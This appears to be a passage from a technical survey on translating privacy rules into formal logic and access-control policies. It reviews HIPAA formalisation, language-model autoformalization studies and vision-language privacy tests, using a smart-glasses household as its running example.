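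Garg, Jia and Datta (2011), in *A Logical Method for Policy Enforcement over Evolving Audit Logs*, counted how common these are. The HIPAA formulas contain 881 atoms, or basic statements, of which 578 (66%) are subjective in this sense. With some design effort, such as standard message formats, a program could check 402 of the 578. That leaves 176, or 20% of the total. The remaining atoms are unevenly spread over the clauses:

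| Share of a clause's atoms that a program could check | HIPAA clauses |
|---|---|
| All | 17 |
| At least 80%, but not all | 24 |
| 50% to 79% | 29 |
| Some, but under half | 8 |
| None | 6 |

DeYoung and colleagues instead estimated that 17 of the 84 HIPAA clauses and 8 of the 15 GLBA clauses need no human checking for each disclosure. Another 30 HIPAA clauses and 4 GLBA clauses need a little work from a trained non-expert. The other 37 HIPAA clauses (44%) and 3 GLBA clauses (20%) need substantial work from a medical or legal expert. These are the researchers' own estimates, and they count every clause equally, even though a hospital might use one clause hundreds of times a day and another once a decade.

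The fall from 66% to 20% would be hard to repeat for a camera. It relies partly on senders attaching machine-readable labels to their messages, whereas in a home the perception step would have to supply the labels. *PIMENTO* (Sadia, Chen and Roy Chowdhury, 2026) describes a similar problem with free text, where sensitive information may be paraphrased or emerge only from a combination of harmless facts.

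### Checking what the log can settle

Garg and colleagues also devised an algorithm, called reduce, that checks as much of a policy as the available records allow. It marks each atom as true, false or unknown, then simplifies the formula and returns what is left.

Consider a household version of one of their examples. A picture of a guest may go out only if the recipient is a relative of the guest and the purpose is to get help, or if the guest consented earlier:

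(relative ∧ to-get-help) ∨ consented-earlier

Only a person can judge the purpose. The result depends on the other two facts:

- If the log contains the guest's consent, the formula is true and the picture was allowed.
- If the recipient is an advertising company and the guest hasn't consented, the formula is false. Nobody has to consider the purpose.
- If the recipient is the guest's sister and the guest hasn't consented, the formula reduces to "to-get-help", and a person has to decide.

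Garg and colleagues proved that the algorithm always finishes, and that the shortened policy it returns contains only atoms whose value is unknown and gives the same result as the original, whatever information arrives later. A missing consent record counts as "false" only if the log is complete. Otherwise consent is unknown too, and the person has two questions to answer. *Policy auditing over incomplete logs* (2011) reports that an implementation was fast enough for practical use, though the tests used simulated logs.

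The algorithm was mainly meant for audits after the fact because, as DeYoung and colleagues point out, a doctor in an emergency can't wait for someone to approve access to a record. They say the system should assume that the purpose is proper and check later. An audit can't retrieve a picture of a guest from a company's server, but Datta and colleagues note that the algorithm can also run before an action. It then approves the action, rejects it, or lists the conditions that somebody must check first. The household's engine could withhold the picture until the wearer has answered.

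People can answer only a limited number of questions. *Audit Mechanisms for Privacy Protection in Healthcare Environments*, by Datta, Blocki and colleagues, gives the example of a hospital that has $3,000 per audit cycle. Each inspection costs $100, so the hospital can inspect 30 accesses out of 100. If it chose them at random, it would miss a single improper access 70% of the time. The researchers therefore developed a second algorithm that learns from past audits how much to inspect and how often. For the glasses, the limit is the wearer's patience. If the assistant made one request a minute and one in ten left a question open, the wearer would have to answer six questions an hour.

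### Why purpose involves a plan

Many privacy rules allow a use of data only for a stated purpose. HIPAA lets a hospital disclose health information for treatment, and the household might let pictures leave the house "to find lost things". A request can include a purpose attribute, such as `purpose == "find keys"`, but the app requesting the picture fills it in. Sending the frame looks the same whether the company wants to find the keys or study the furniture.

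Tschantz, Datta and Wing (2011), in *On the Semantics of Purpose Requirements in Privacy Policies*, define purpose through planning. They start from the Markov decision process, a mathematical model of an agent that tries to maximize its score by choosing actions with uncertain results, and modify it to exclude redundant actions. They then define when a whole sequence of actions is only for a purpose and when it is not, and derive an auditing algorithm from that definition.

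The lost keys example shows why the sequence matters. Suppose that sending the part of the frame with the desk gives a 90% chance of finding the keys. If sending the guest's part as well leaves the chance at 90%, that upload contributes nothing and doesn't belong in a plan for finding keys. If the guest might be holding the keys, so that the chance rises to 93%, the same upload could belong in the plan. To tell these cases apart, an auditor needs a model of where keys are likely to be and a record of what else the assistant did, neither of which is part of a single request.

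Later use is also a difficulty, because the company might find the keys and then keep the frame to train a product. DeYoung and colleagues found that HIPAA doesn't make clear whether the purpose of a disclosure limits how the recipient can use the data afterwards. If a hospital gives data to a health authority to control a disease, the authority might have to use them only for that, or it might be free to use them for any other lawful purpose. The stricter reading protects patients better, but it can also obstruct their care. In one of the researchers' examples, a doctor sends blood to a laboratory and forgets to list billing as a purpose. The laboratory never completes the analysis because it can't charge for it.

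A system's design can sometimes guarantee the purpose of a disclosure. DeYoung and colleagues give the example of a hospital information desk that can read only the patient directory and answers only directory questions, so everything it discloses is for directory purposes and nobody has to check each case. The household could give its key finder only the image regions around possible keys and let it send an answer only to the wearer. This replaces a question about intentions with limits on access and information flow, which software can verify. But the approach works only for purposes narrow enough to have their own component.

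### Ambiguities that were already in the text

Despite these losses, translating a law into logic is likely to expose gaps that can go unnoticed in prose for years. DeYoung and colleagues found one in the GLBA clause that limits how recipients pass on information. Suppose a bank sends a customer's data to company A, which lawfully passes them to company B, and B wants to send them to company C. The clause restricts only companies that received the data from a financial institution. B received them from A, so the clause doesn't apply, and the protection ends after two transfers.

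The researchers propose a repair that covers any data that originated at a financial institution. The logic can define this recursively: a company's data originated at the bank if the company got them directly from the bank or from someone whose data originated there. A household rule that stops the cousin from forwarding the wearer's pictures has the same gap, because it doesn't stop the cousin's friend from forwarding a copy.

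DeYoung and colleagues also found an ambiguity about timing. B may receive the data only if the bank could lawfully have sent them to B directly, but the clause doesn't specify whether that must be true now or at some earlier time. The researchers write that the intended meaning is unclear to them, and they choose the present. Their discussion is useful to a legislator, but someone who reads only the formula will see a definite rule, with no sign that the translators had to guess. A household can resolve such ambiguities more easily than the translators of a statute, because it can ask the people who wrote the rule and change the wording.

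By 2010, at least three teams had formalised the HIPAA section on treatment and payment, each in a different language. DeYoung and colleagues compare how much of the law each effort covers and what each language can express. They don't compare the verdicts that the versions would give on the same disclosures, so their comparison doesn't show how often two experts would make the same choices.

For a small policy, a solver could make that comparison exactly, but a single agreement rate might mislead. Suppose the toy household has 720 possible requests and two actions, sending a picture and, say, saving it. If one translator applies the study rule to both actions and the other applies it only to sending, they disagree on 12 requests (three guest states times four apps) and agree on 98.3% of the total. But they disagree on half of the 24 requests that involve a document in the study.

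### The household's three rules

The first rule, "no documents from the study", looks easiest, but the word "document" is open-ended, and someone has to decide whether it covers a handwritten note or a laptop that displays a letter. "From the study" has two readings. The Cedar rule tests the room the letter is in now, so it no longer protects the letter once the wearer carries it into the kitchen. The other reading is

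document(i) ∧ (item i was in the study at some earlier time) implies do not send i,

which resembles the repair to GLBA. It requires the system to recognise the same letter in different frames. The rule also has exceptions that nobody wrote down. If the wearer holds up the letter and asks the assistant to read it aloud, both versions refuse, which is probably not what the household wanted.

For the second rule, "no guests without their consent", the logic of norms offers more than a yes-or-no attribute. A picture m may go to a recipient p only if, for every guest q in m,

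(q has not withdrawn consent) since (q consented to p receiving such pictures).

Cedar can enforce this if another component keeps the history and supplies the result. That component must check every guest shown, and it needs a rule for which moment counts. Suppose the glasses record Ben at eight o'clock with his consent, he withdraws it at nine, and the wearer tries to send the recording at ten. The household's sentence doesn't specify whether to test consent at the time of recording, which would allow the wearer to send it, or at the time of sending, which would not.

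If the wearer had already sent the recording at half past eight, Ben might expect the recipient to delete it. No decision at half past eight can establish that the recipient will meet this future obligation. HIPAA also contains future obligations, such as answering patients' requests for their records, typically within 30 days.

The consent rule also lacks an exception for emergencies, such as sending a picture of an unconscious guest to a doctor. HIPAA's rules on hospital directories are a possible model. A hospital must normally let patients opt out of the directory. If this isn't practicable, for example because the patient is in a coma, the hospital may list them anyway, but it must offer the choice once doing so becomes practicable. DeYoung and colleagues can express the order of events exactly, but "practicable" remains a predicate that a person has to judge.

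The third rule, "nothing a guest would find embarrassing", has a short translation. For every guest q in a picture m that goes to p,

¬embarrassing(q, m, p).

The recipient belongs in the formula because Ben might let his sister, but not his employer, see the wine stain. The formula still leaves "embarrassing" undefined, like the grey concepts in HIPAA.

The predicate also depends on the viewpoint of the person shown. In the HIPAA clause on violent crime, the hospital making the disclosure holds the belief itself, so it can report it. In the household's rule, the belief is Ben's, about a picture he hasn't seen. If the wearer answers for him, the rule changes to "nothing the wearer thinks would embarrass a guest", and if a VLM answers, it changes to "nothing the model classifies as embarrassing".

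Two lines of research on contextual integrity address parts of this problem. In *Crowdsourced, Actionable and Verifiable Contextual Informational Norms*, Shvartzshnaider, Tong and colleagues (2016) translate users' expectations into rules in Datalog, a simple logic language, because fixed rules are a poor fit for changing expectations. This could reveal what most guests would mind, but Ben may mind different things. CPS-VO's *Contextual Integrity for Computer Systems* (2019) reports that Tschantz and Nissenbaum put a layer of interpreted predicates between the norms and the recorded facts, so their model can represent people who disagree about the state of a system. For example, the wearer and Ben could accept the same norm but disagree about whether the stain is embarrassing. The household would have to decide whose view the engine uses.

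### What a reviewer can settle in advance

Some of these problems disappear once someone makes a decision, and others return with every picture. A simple test separates them. As before, a(x) stands for the attributes of a scene x. Let v(x) be the verdict that the rule's author would give after seeing the scene. A formula over the attributes can match the rule exactly only if

a(x) = a(x′) implies v(x) = v(x′).

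If two scenes have the same attributes but deserve different verdicts, every formula gets one of them wrong.

The word "document" can pass this test. A reviewer who notices the laptop problem can add "screen with text" to the vocabulary and decide once how to treat it. DeYoung and colleagues describe a similar solution for the annual privacy notice that GLBA requires banks to send. No program can judge whether a message is a proper notice, but a bank's lawyers can approve one standard text, and that approval covers every customer who receives it.

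Embarrassment is harder to write as a formula because two guests can react differently to nearly identical pictures. Suppose the vocabulary includes "guest with stained clothes", and that in 100 such scenes the guest would mind the picture in 70 and laugh in 30. A formula that forbids them all causes 30 needless refusals, and one that permits them all causes 70 false permits. More attributes, such as the recipient or the occasion, could divide the scenes into more uniform groups, but some groups will stay mixed. A ceiling that rules out false permits has to deny every mixed group.

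The losses differ in how much the household can do beforehand:

| Loss | Example | What the household can settle in advance |
|---|---|---|
| Open-ended terms | A laptop that displays a letter | Nearly everything, by extending the vocabulary |
| Unstated exceptions | An unconscious guest | The exceptions that somebody thinks of |
| Purpose | A frame that the company keeps after finding the keys | Purposes narrow enough for a separate component |
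| Consent over time | Ben withdraws consent after the recording | Which moment counts, but not whether a recipient later deletes the picture |
| Viewpoint of the person shown | Whether Ben minds the stain | Very little, apart from a stricter rule |

A stricter rule would let the glasses send a picture of a guest to a recipient only after the guest has seen it and approved it for that recipient. The system can record approvals, so a solver can check the rule without a definition of "embarrassing". However, guests would have to review every picture of themselves, including the many that nobody would mind, and a guest who had gone home or fallen asleep would block every picture still awaiting their approval.

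## Experiments in translating rules with language models

Few households could write their own rules as formulas, but a language model can translate them in seconds. Researchers call this task autoformalization. It is hard to tell whether a formula means the same thing as the original rule. Researchers have measured this in very different ways, and a translation can score well on one measure and badly on another.

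### From a policy to English and back

In the simplest test, from *Neurosymbolic Characterization for Reliable Access Control Policy Analysis* (Vatsa, Hall and Eiers, 2025), a model explained each of 587 Amazon Web Services policies in English. In a fresh conversation, the model wrote a new policy from the explanation alone. The translation succeeded only if the old and new policies permitted exactly the same requests, which software can check for all requests at once.

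Ordinary models succeeded on between 15.4% and 45.8% of the policies. Reasoning models work through intermediate steps before they answer. Most of them succeeded on at least 86.4% of the policies, and the best reached 93.7%, but one reached only 36.0%. The models date from 2025, so newer ones may do better.

The model also explained its new policy, so the researchers could compare the two explanations. Among the reasoning models, the explanations were 90.7% to 96.0% similar on average, even for the model that rebuilt only 36.0% of the policies. Two policies can therefore have similar explanations in English and still permit different requests. Some earlier experiments relied on similarity of wording. *LMN* (Sonune, Rai and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-3.5 to turn written access rules into attribute rules and scored the results by their resemblance to a reference text. That kind of measure would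 rate "unless a guest is present" and "when a guest is present" as nearly the same, although they have opposite meanings.

In a third test, the models received a policy and 20 requests and had to predict whether the policy would permit each one. It permitted half of them, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. The reasoning models were right 59.1% to 67.9% of the time. Most of them were much better at rewriting a policy than at applying it, which is a reason to let a model write the household's policy and leave the decisions to a fixed engine.

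Equivalence is a strict measure, but it doesn't distinguish between kinds of error. A policy fails whether it wrongly permits one request, wrongly permits thousands, or denies everything. The 6.3% of policies that the best model got wrong may therefore include both leaks and needless refusals.

A household also can't run this test, because it has only a sentence, with no correct policy to compare the translation with. Vatsa, Hall and Eiers call this problem the "Verifiable Synthesis Paradox". Nobody needs a language model to translate a complete and unambiguous specification, since an ordinary compiler can do it, but if the specification is ambiguous, there is no definite policy to check the model's output against.

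Their solution is a tool that helps people read the finished policy. It calculates an exact pattern that matches every permitted request, and a model rewrites the pattern in a more readable form. The tool keeps the rewritten version only if counting shows that it covers nearly the same requests. In a user study, this raised accuracy from 39% to 93% on the hardest part of reviewing a policy change.

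### Building a target before the policy

AutoCedar addresses the paradox by building the missing reference first, in pieces small enough to review. Vatsa and colleagues demonstrate it on a musician who shares a new album through an app. Band members and the producer may download tracks, but nobody may download a track under embargo. Fans may stream a track once it is out, and the app denies everything else. The system works in five steps:

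1. **Vocabulary.** The model proposes a schema one declaration at a time, for example that every album has a band. A reviewer, who may be a person or another model, approves or rejects each declaration.
2. **Structure.** The model sorts the sentences into ways to get access and restrictions on access. Here, band membership and being the producer are separate ways to download, and the embargo restricts both. If the text leaves open whether its list of ways is complete, the system asks the reviewer.
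3. **Conditions.** The model writes each condition as a short Cedar rule, called an atom, such as `principal.isProducer`. A solver confirms that the atom permits some requests but not all of them, and the reviewer then compares it with the original sentence.
4. **Target.** The system calculates floors and ceilings from the approved pieces, without using the model.
5. **Policy.** The model writes a policy, and the solver checks it against every floor and ceiling. If a check fails, the model tries again, up to 20 times by default.

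Let m mean that the user belongs to the band, p that the user is the producer, and e that the track is under embargo. The two floors for downloading are

m ∧ ¬e and p ∧ ¬e,

and the ceiling is

(m ∨ p) ∧ ¬e.

The ceiling is the two floors combined, because the musician's text rules out every other way to download. The policy must therefore permit exactly these requests, and the model can vary only how the policy is written. If the text had not ruled out other ways, the ceiling would have been ¬e, and the policy could have let other people download too.

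To show how the feedback works, the researchers deleted the embargo rule from a correct policy. The solver returned a counterexample in which the producer, who isn't in the band, downloads a track under embargo. AutoCedar passed the counterexample to the model with an instruction to tighten the policy. When a policy fails a floor, AutoCedar instructs the model to loosen it.

AutoCedar's feedback helps. In a test on 100 tasks with ready-made targets, GPT-5.5 met the target in 85 when it had one attempt and saw only the schema and the prose. It met the target in 94 when it could retry with the solver's plain messages, and in all 100 with AutoCedar's fuller feedback.

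The target covers only actions that the text mentions, which leaves a privacy gap. If the household's rules mention sending pictures but not saving them, no floor or ceiling applies to saving, so a policy that let every app save every frame would pass all the checks.

### How often the target was right

Vatsa and colleagues ran two tests against answers they prepared without looking at the system's output. In one, they compiled 200 reference policies from structured specifications and had a language model rewrite each specification as prose. They gave this prose and the correct schema to both AutoCedar and a direct method, in which the same model wrote the policy.

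The other test used 316 requests based on requirements for a course-registration, a conference-reviewing and a health-record system. Here each method had to generate its own schema, so a request could fail because the schema could not express it.

| Result | AutoCedar | Direct generation |
|---|---|---|
| Policies equivalent to the reference | 178 of 200 (89.0%) | 132 of 200 (66.0%) |
| Requests the schema could express | 270 of 316 (85.4%) | 253 of 316 (80.1%) |
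| Correct decisions on those requests | 268 of 270 (99.3%) | 109 of 253 (43.1%) |

If requests that could not be expressed count as failures, AutoCedar handled 84.8% of the 316 requests correctly and direct generation handled 34.5%. Of the direct method's 144 wrong decisions, 138 concerned health records. Its schema for health records had many generic resources and broad actions, which made most requests easy to express but lost the distinctions that the rules depended on. A household schema whose only kind of object is "picture" would also lose such distinctions.

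The 89.0% figure may be optimistic for a household. The researchers note that their prose was more explicit than real requirements documents. They also haven't yet tested the system with human reviewers, so it is unclear how carefully a householder would read dozens of atoms.

### Nineteen verified policies that were wrong

AutoCedar finished 197 of the 200 cases, and every finished policy passed its checks. But 19 of these policies differed from the reference, and in all 19 the target was wrong. In 16 cases, a floor contained requests that the reference denies; in two, a ceiling excluded requests that the reference allows; and one case had both faults.

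The 17 cases with a floor that was too wide are the serious ones. Let G be the set of requests that the reference permits, F the floor and P the finished policy. The solver has proved that F ⊆ sem(P). If a request r is in F but not in G, then r is also in sem(P), so the proof guarantees that the policy permits a request it should deny. If the model had written the correct policy, the solver would have rejected it and AutoCedar would have prompted the model to loosen it.

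About one verified policy in twelve had this fault. The ceilings couldn't detect it, because the system calculates them from the same approved pieces and every floor lies inside its ceilings. A ceiling from a separate source might detect it. If the household itself wrote the rule "no document from the study may leave", a solver could compare the rule's formula with each floor and report any floor that required an app to send the bank letter.

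A mistake in the vocabulary is harder to catch than one in a condition. The "band member" rule that would admit members of any band, for example, arises if the schema stores each user's role as text:

```
principal.role == "band member"
```

In the actual run, the model linked each track to its album, each album to its band and each band to its members, and the rule became

```
resource.album.band.members.contains(principal)
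```

which only this band's members pass.

With the first schema, every later check would still have passed. A reviewer who compared the atom with the sentence would have seen "band member" in both. The solver would have confirmed that the atom permits some requests and denies others, and the floor, the ceiling and the policy would all have used the same test. To expose the mistake, the solver would need a counterexample in which somebody from another band downloads the album. But in this vocabulary that person has the same attributes as a member of the right band, so the solver cannot tell the two requests apart.

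Someone therefore has to notice the mistake while reviewing the vocabulary. If they notice it later, AutoCedar makes it easier to correct, because it records which sentence each piece came from and reopens only the affected pieces.

### Policies with nothing to compare them to

Most software projects have no trusted reference policy. *Reparo* (Mostofa, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) generated policies for 228 such projects from their code, comments and documentation. One model wrote each policy, and a different model used the same material to write test requests and their expected answers.

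After automatic repairs, 99% to 100% of the policies were valid, meaning they passed the official checking tool for their language (OpenFGA, Cedar or Rego). Their decisions matched the expected answers less often, at 98.2% to 99.6% of the time in OpenFGA, 82.0% to 86.5% in Cedar, and 76.3% to 80.2% in Rego. Some of the disagreements came from errors in the tests, since people who reviewed 390 test cases judged 91.5% to 96.9% of them correct.

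Agreement between the models doesn't prove that a policy is right either, because both worked from the same material and may have misread it in the same way, as Mostofa and colleagues acknowledge. In their bookstore project, a reader could easily miss a comment in the code that gives a publisher called Dante access to one book that William owns, an exception to the rule that publishers see only their own books. A household's exceptions are even less likely to be in one place, and some exist only in people's heads.

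People find this work difficult too. Depending on the language, 40.6% to 55.7% of the policies that the projects' own developers wrote failed the official checking tool.

### A medical policy that blocked nearly every write

Mondl, Maisel and Brock (2026), in *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code*, used Gemini 3 Pro to write Cedar rules from an 88-rule policy for software agents that work with medical records. Other researchers had written the policy and hand-coded 23 of its rules as guardrails. Cedar's tools rejected drafts with errors or contradictions, and a second model judged whether the Cedar rules matched the policy's text.

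They then replayed recorded runs of medical agents and counted how many the Cedar rules would have blocked. The agents had used plain web requests, tools that accept only certain kinds of input, or those tools with the hand-coded guardrails added.

| Tasks | Setup | Runs blocked | Blocked among runs that tried to write |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Web requests | 91 of 300 | 89 of 89 |
| Ordinary | Tools | 173 of 300 | 79 of 84 |
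| Ordinary | Tools and guardrails | 167 of 300 | 85 of 86 |
| Adversarial | Web requests | 36 of 50 | 34 of 34 |
| Adversarial | Tools | 41 of 50 | 33 of 33 |
| Adversarial | Tools and guardrails | 42 of 49 | 32 of 32 |

Mondl and colleagues present the high block rates as evidence that their rules cover more of the policy than the hand-coded guardrails do. But a high block rate doesn't show that the rules block the right actions. A single rule that forbade all writing would score 100% in the last column, even though the ordinary tasks include work that a hospital wants done. The study didn't measure whether an agent can still do its job under the rules.

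Much of the blocking came from two rules, which require the agent to restate the patient's identity and get the user's confirmation before it writes anything. Each fired 416 times. The agents in the recorded runs seem to have rarely done this, so the rules stopped both useful and harmful writes. Those blocks may well follow the policy exactly, but they don't show that an agent could work under it. Some of the other rules that fired came from constraints the researchers had copied from an existing server, not from the policy's text.

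The privacy rules show what the translation left out. The policy's section on privacy has seven rules, and five have no Cedar version:

- Refuse requests for patient data that have nothing to do with care.
- Don't help anyone re-identify patients.
- Summarise instead of giving details.
- Leave out direct identifiers.
- Don't paste whole records.

All five concern the content of the agent's answers, which no attribute in the schema describes.

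The other two rules became narrower when translated into Cedar. A rule that patient data may be used only for patient care became a check that the request's purpose field, if it has one, contains the words "patient care". The agent fills in this field itself. A rule about keeping queries narrow became a limit of 50 results.

These omissions matter more because the policy begins with a rule that permits everything, and its other rules only forbid. If a prohibition isn't translated into Cedar, the action it was meant to forbid stays allowed. Under default deny, the action would be allowed only if a permit rule covered it.

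### Privacy norms as database views

PIMENTO uses the safer default of releasing data only if a norm permits the flow and no other norm forbids it. Sadia and colleagues designed it for questions about collections of text, such as doctors' notes, that another system has already turned into a database. A language model translates each clause of a privacy policy into views, which are stored database queries whose results behave like tables.

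In one example, a norm allows a senior doctor to disclose a patient's diagnosis to a trainee for treatment if the doctor supervises the trainee and the trainee is on the patient's care team. One view finds the senior doctors and another finds the trainees. Further views find every place where the database stores diagnoses and check the two conditions. When somebody asks a question, PIMENTO decides what they may see without using the language model. It fills in who is asking and why, collects everything the norms permit and subtracts everything they forbid.

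Because the norms refer to a real database, PIMENTO can check some of the translation automatically. It reports any clause that produced no view and any set of norms that together permit nothing. It also follows known connections between facts. If the policy forbids revealing whether a patient has HIV, and a diagnosis would reveal it, PIMENTO withholds the diagnosis. A household that doesn't want to reveal that someone is staying could use the same check to withhold pictures of a guest bed that has been made up, provided somebody had recorded the connection.

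The researchers compared the model's views with human-written views on 150 cases from each of three areas. They scored the translation by F1, which combines the share of the model's mappings that are correct with the share of the correct mappings that it found. They also measured how often the final answers revealed forbidden information, and compared PIMENTO with two methods that rely on a language model to enforce the policy. In one, the model received the policy and applied it while answering. In the other, AirGapAgent, a trusted model first removed the information it classified as forbidden.

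| Area | F1 of the translation | Leaks, model with policy | Leaks, AirGapAgent | Leaks, PIMENTO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health | 68.0% | 18.0% | 6.7% | 0.0% |
| Consumer data | 71.2% | 52.3% | 38.9% | 2.1% |
| Children's data | 89.7% | 44.3% | 7.4% | 1.3% |

PIMENTO leaked nothing in any area when it used views written by people, so all of its leaks came from the translation. This matches a general theorem that if the translation is faithful, the views authorise exactly the flows that the norms permit. The F1 scores show how often the translation may not be faithful.

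The area with the worst translation had no leaks. One likely reason is that mistakes in permissions and prohibitions have different effects. If the model misses part of a permission, PIMENTO withholds data that it could have released, which doesn't count as a leak, whereas missing part of a prohibition can let forbidden data out. HIPAA, one of the laws behind the benchmark, consists mostly of permissions. A household that wanted translation errors to result in refusals could also write its rules as a list of the data that may be released.

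### Checking a translation against itself

When there is no reference formula to check a translation against, a model can translate a rule into logic, back into English and into logic again, and a solver can compare the two formulas. *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair* (Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett, 2026) tested this on 150 traffic rules and 77 wildlife rules from Texas law. If the formulas differed, a model identified the first step that had changed the meaning. The system then repaired that step, redid the later ones and compared the formulas again, up to three times.

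For the traffic rules, Claude Opus 4.6 produced matching formulas in 44.7% of cases without repairs and 85.3% with them. It reached 64.7% when it started from scratch after each failure. The method depends on finding the right step to repair. GPT-5.2 traced the failure to the first step in 83% of its diagnoses and reached 82.7%, slightly less than when it started from scratch. When Claude made the diagnosis and GPT-5.2 did everything else, the figure rose to 90.7%.

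These percentages measure consistency, not correctness. Amrollahi and colleagues also used a small language model to judge whether each rule's English back-translation kept the original meaning. Rules with mismatched formulas appeared to have changed meaning about twice as often as rules with matching ones, so comparing formulas does help detect changes in meaning. But about 16% of the rules with matching formulas also appeared to have changed, although the small model makes mistakes on legal text.

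The method can't detect a loss of meaning in the first translation if later translations preserve the error. Suppose the household's rule is "no guests without their consent", and the first formula forbids sending a picture when a guest is present and no consent is on file. The English version becomes "don't send pictures of a guest unless a consent is on file", and the second formula matches the first. Both formulas have lost the word "their", so if Ana and Ben are guests, Ana's consent is enough to allow a picture of Ben.

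Some rules never produced matching formulas because they used a word missing from the vocabulary, combined "and" and "or" in complicated ways, contained exceptions, or set numerical limits that depend on something else. A household could treat such a failure as a warning that it needs to rewrite the rule or add an attribute to the vocabulary.

### Asking the author

Asking a rule's author questions can recover meaning that isn't in the text. *ClarifySTL* (Fang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that does this before translating requirements into signal temporal logic, a language for quantities that change over time, such as speed. The system first looks for vague expressions. Given "stop sharing soon after a guest arrives", it would ask how many seconds "soon" means.

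The system then looks for ambiguous sentences. It has a model write several formulas for the same sentence, translates them back into English and asks the author about the differences. For the household's consent rule, it could ask whether consent counts when the glasses record or when they send.

On two sets of requirements, the questions and the rest of the system raised formula accuracy over the best earlier method, from 52.8% to 67.1% on one set and from 57.2% to 70.7% on the other. This measure compares formulas symbol by symbol, so it penalises a correct formula that is written differently from the reference. Because one sentence often has several correct translations, Newcomb and Ochoa (2026), in *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic*, judged the meaning of 450 formulas by hand. Fang and colleagues also tested whether each formula gave the same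 verdicts as the reference on sample signals, and agreement rose from 70.3% to 82.7% and from 73.6% to 84.9%.

The system's detectors were about 91% accurate at recognising vague or ambiguous requirements. Three computer science students with basic training in the logic were about 72% accurate at recognising ambiguity. People would probably find ambiguities in their own household's rules at least as hard to spot, which is a reason to have software look for them.

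Experts with at least three years' experience of the logic answered the questions in the main experiment. When different experts answered questions about the same requirement, the resulting formulas matched 87.2% of the time. Some mismatches may come from the translation rather than the answers, but members of a family could easily disagree as often about their own rules.

An answer can also get lost afterwards. In an example by Fang and colleagues, a requirement says that if signal x₁ exceeds 0.2 between seconds 10 and 150, signal x₂ will decrease "for the next 30 seconds". The system asks when the 30 seconds begin, and the user replies that they begin when x₁ first exceeds 0.2. The final formula is

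F[10,150](x₁ > 0.2) → G[0,30](x₂ < 0.5),

where F means "at some time in this interval" and G means "at every time in this interval". By the paper's own definitions, both intervals count from the same starting point. The formula therefore restricts x₂ during the first 30 seconds, even if x₁ doesn't exceed 0.2 until second 140. The system rechecks the clarified sentence for vagueness and ambiguity, but the formula comes after those checks. A round trip through English might have caught the mistake.

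### Which losses these methods can find

The hand translations of privacy law lost meaning in several ways, and the methods above can find some of these losses better than others:

| Loss | What can reveal it | What still gets through |
|---|---|---|
| Open-ended terms | Review of the vocabulary, or a failed round trip | An attribute that treats different people or things as the same |
| Unstated exceptions | The question whether a list is complete | Exceptions that nobody thinks of |
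| Purpose | A report that a clause has no translation | A purpose field that the requester fills in |
| Consent over time | A question about which moment counts | What the recipient does later |
| Viewpoint of the person shown | A reviewer who asks who will supply the attribute | An attribute that only repeats the rule's own word |

None of these experiments used rules about images. Their rules concern files, medical records, vehicles or signals, and the software usually has a record of the facts that the rules test. AutoCedar's 89.0%, for example, measures the translation of sentences into formulas, not perception.

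The last row of the table is the most awkward for a camera, because a model can translate the household's third rule without any apparent difficulty:

```
forbid (principal, action == Action::"send", resource)
when { resource.embarrassingToGuest };
```

If the schema declares this attribute, the rule is valid Cedar, and a solver can compare it with a ceiling. Translating the rule into English and back would probably leave it unchanged, since the formula only repeats the sentence. Like the hand-written version, it leaves the whole judgement to whatever sets the attribute's value, which in smart glasses would have to be a vision-language model.

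## Tests of models that decide what an image may reveal

Setting an attribute such as `embarrassingToGuest` takes judgement, and researchers have begun to test that judgement in vision-language models. The models are usually right about what is private when asked directly, but they do much worse when they have to find the private thing in a cluttered room or when hiding it interferes with a task.

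### SituGuard's inputs and answers

SituGuard, the 2025 prototype for homes, leaves the decision to the model. In the design that Zhang, Yi and colleagues (2025) describe, the model receives three kinds of facts. Each visible thing has a low, middle or high sensitivity. The room is a sleeping, working or living space. The remaining facts concern company and time, such as whether guests or children are present. Software puts all this into a prompt, together with any rules the user has already set, and instructs the model to work out what the camera may collect. The prompt contains no worked examples. The model replies in JSON, a text format that other programs can read. For the household's frame, the reply might look like this:

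```
{ "keys": "keep",
  "letter": "hide",
  "guest_face": "hide",
  "guest_shirt": "keep" }
```

The researchers tested five VLMs on three collections of pictures. DIPA has 1,495 images and DIPA2 has 1,304, and in both, people in Japan and the UK had marked what they considered private. PA-HMDB51 has 515 short videos with labels for features such as faces and nudity. Each picture came with a randomly chosen type of user, such as a "privacy fundamentalist" or someone "privacy unconcerned". The VLM recommended what to obscure, and a language model and 36 people rated the recommendations from 1 (very inappropriate) to 5 (very appropriate). The averages were:

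| Model | Rated by a language model | Rated by people |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 3.99 | 4.00 |
| Qwen-VL-Max | 3.96 | 3.81 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 3.69 | 3.68 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 3.51 | 3.61 |
| GPT-4o | 3.28 | 3.25 |

All five models belong to an earlier generation, so these scores are out of date, but the comparison of inputs will probably remain valid for longer. On the videos, raters gave Qwen-VL-Max 4.15 when it had every input, 3.71 when it didn't know the type of user, 3.48 when sensitivity was the only context, and 2.75 with no context. The room and the people present clearly mattered to the raters, which supports including both in any vocabulary for a written policy.

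### What an average rating hides

If people rate 100 recommendations and the average is 4.00, every recommendation could have received a 4, or 75 could have received a 5 and 25 a 1. With an average of m, the share of ones is at most (5 − m)/4, which is 25% here.

No such limit exists for false permits, because a recommendation can leak something and still get a good rating. The JSON reply above handles three of the four items correctly, and a reasonable rater might give it a 4 even though it releases the stained shirt. Ratings also fall when a model hides too much, so a low score doesn't necessarily indicate a leak. To calculate a limit such as 3/n, a tester has to decide for each case whether the model released something it shouldn't have, then count the cases where it did.

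It is also unclear what the raters rewarded. Zhang, Yi and colleagues praise the two best models for stating the purposes of data collection and the user's rights. Such statements belong in a company's legal privacy notice and do not hide any objects in a picture.

*SituGuard* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) describes a working prototype and a separate study with 12 people. In the prototype, a small detector on a headset names the objects in view. Qwen3-8B, a text-only language model on a laptop, reads the objects' names and positions, the task, the app and the rules, but never receives the picture. It answers yes or no for each object, and the software paints a white box over every object that gets a "no". The detector's precision is 0.67, like VisGuardian's, and the model can't protect an object that the detector misses. The model is also slower than the camera, so each decision applies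 until the next one is ready, even if the scene changes in between.

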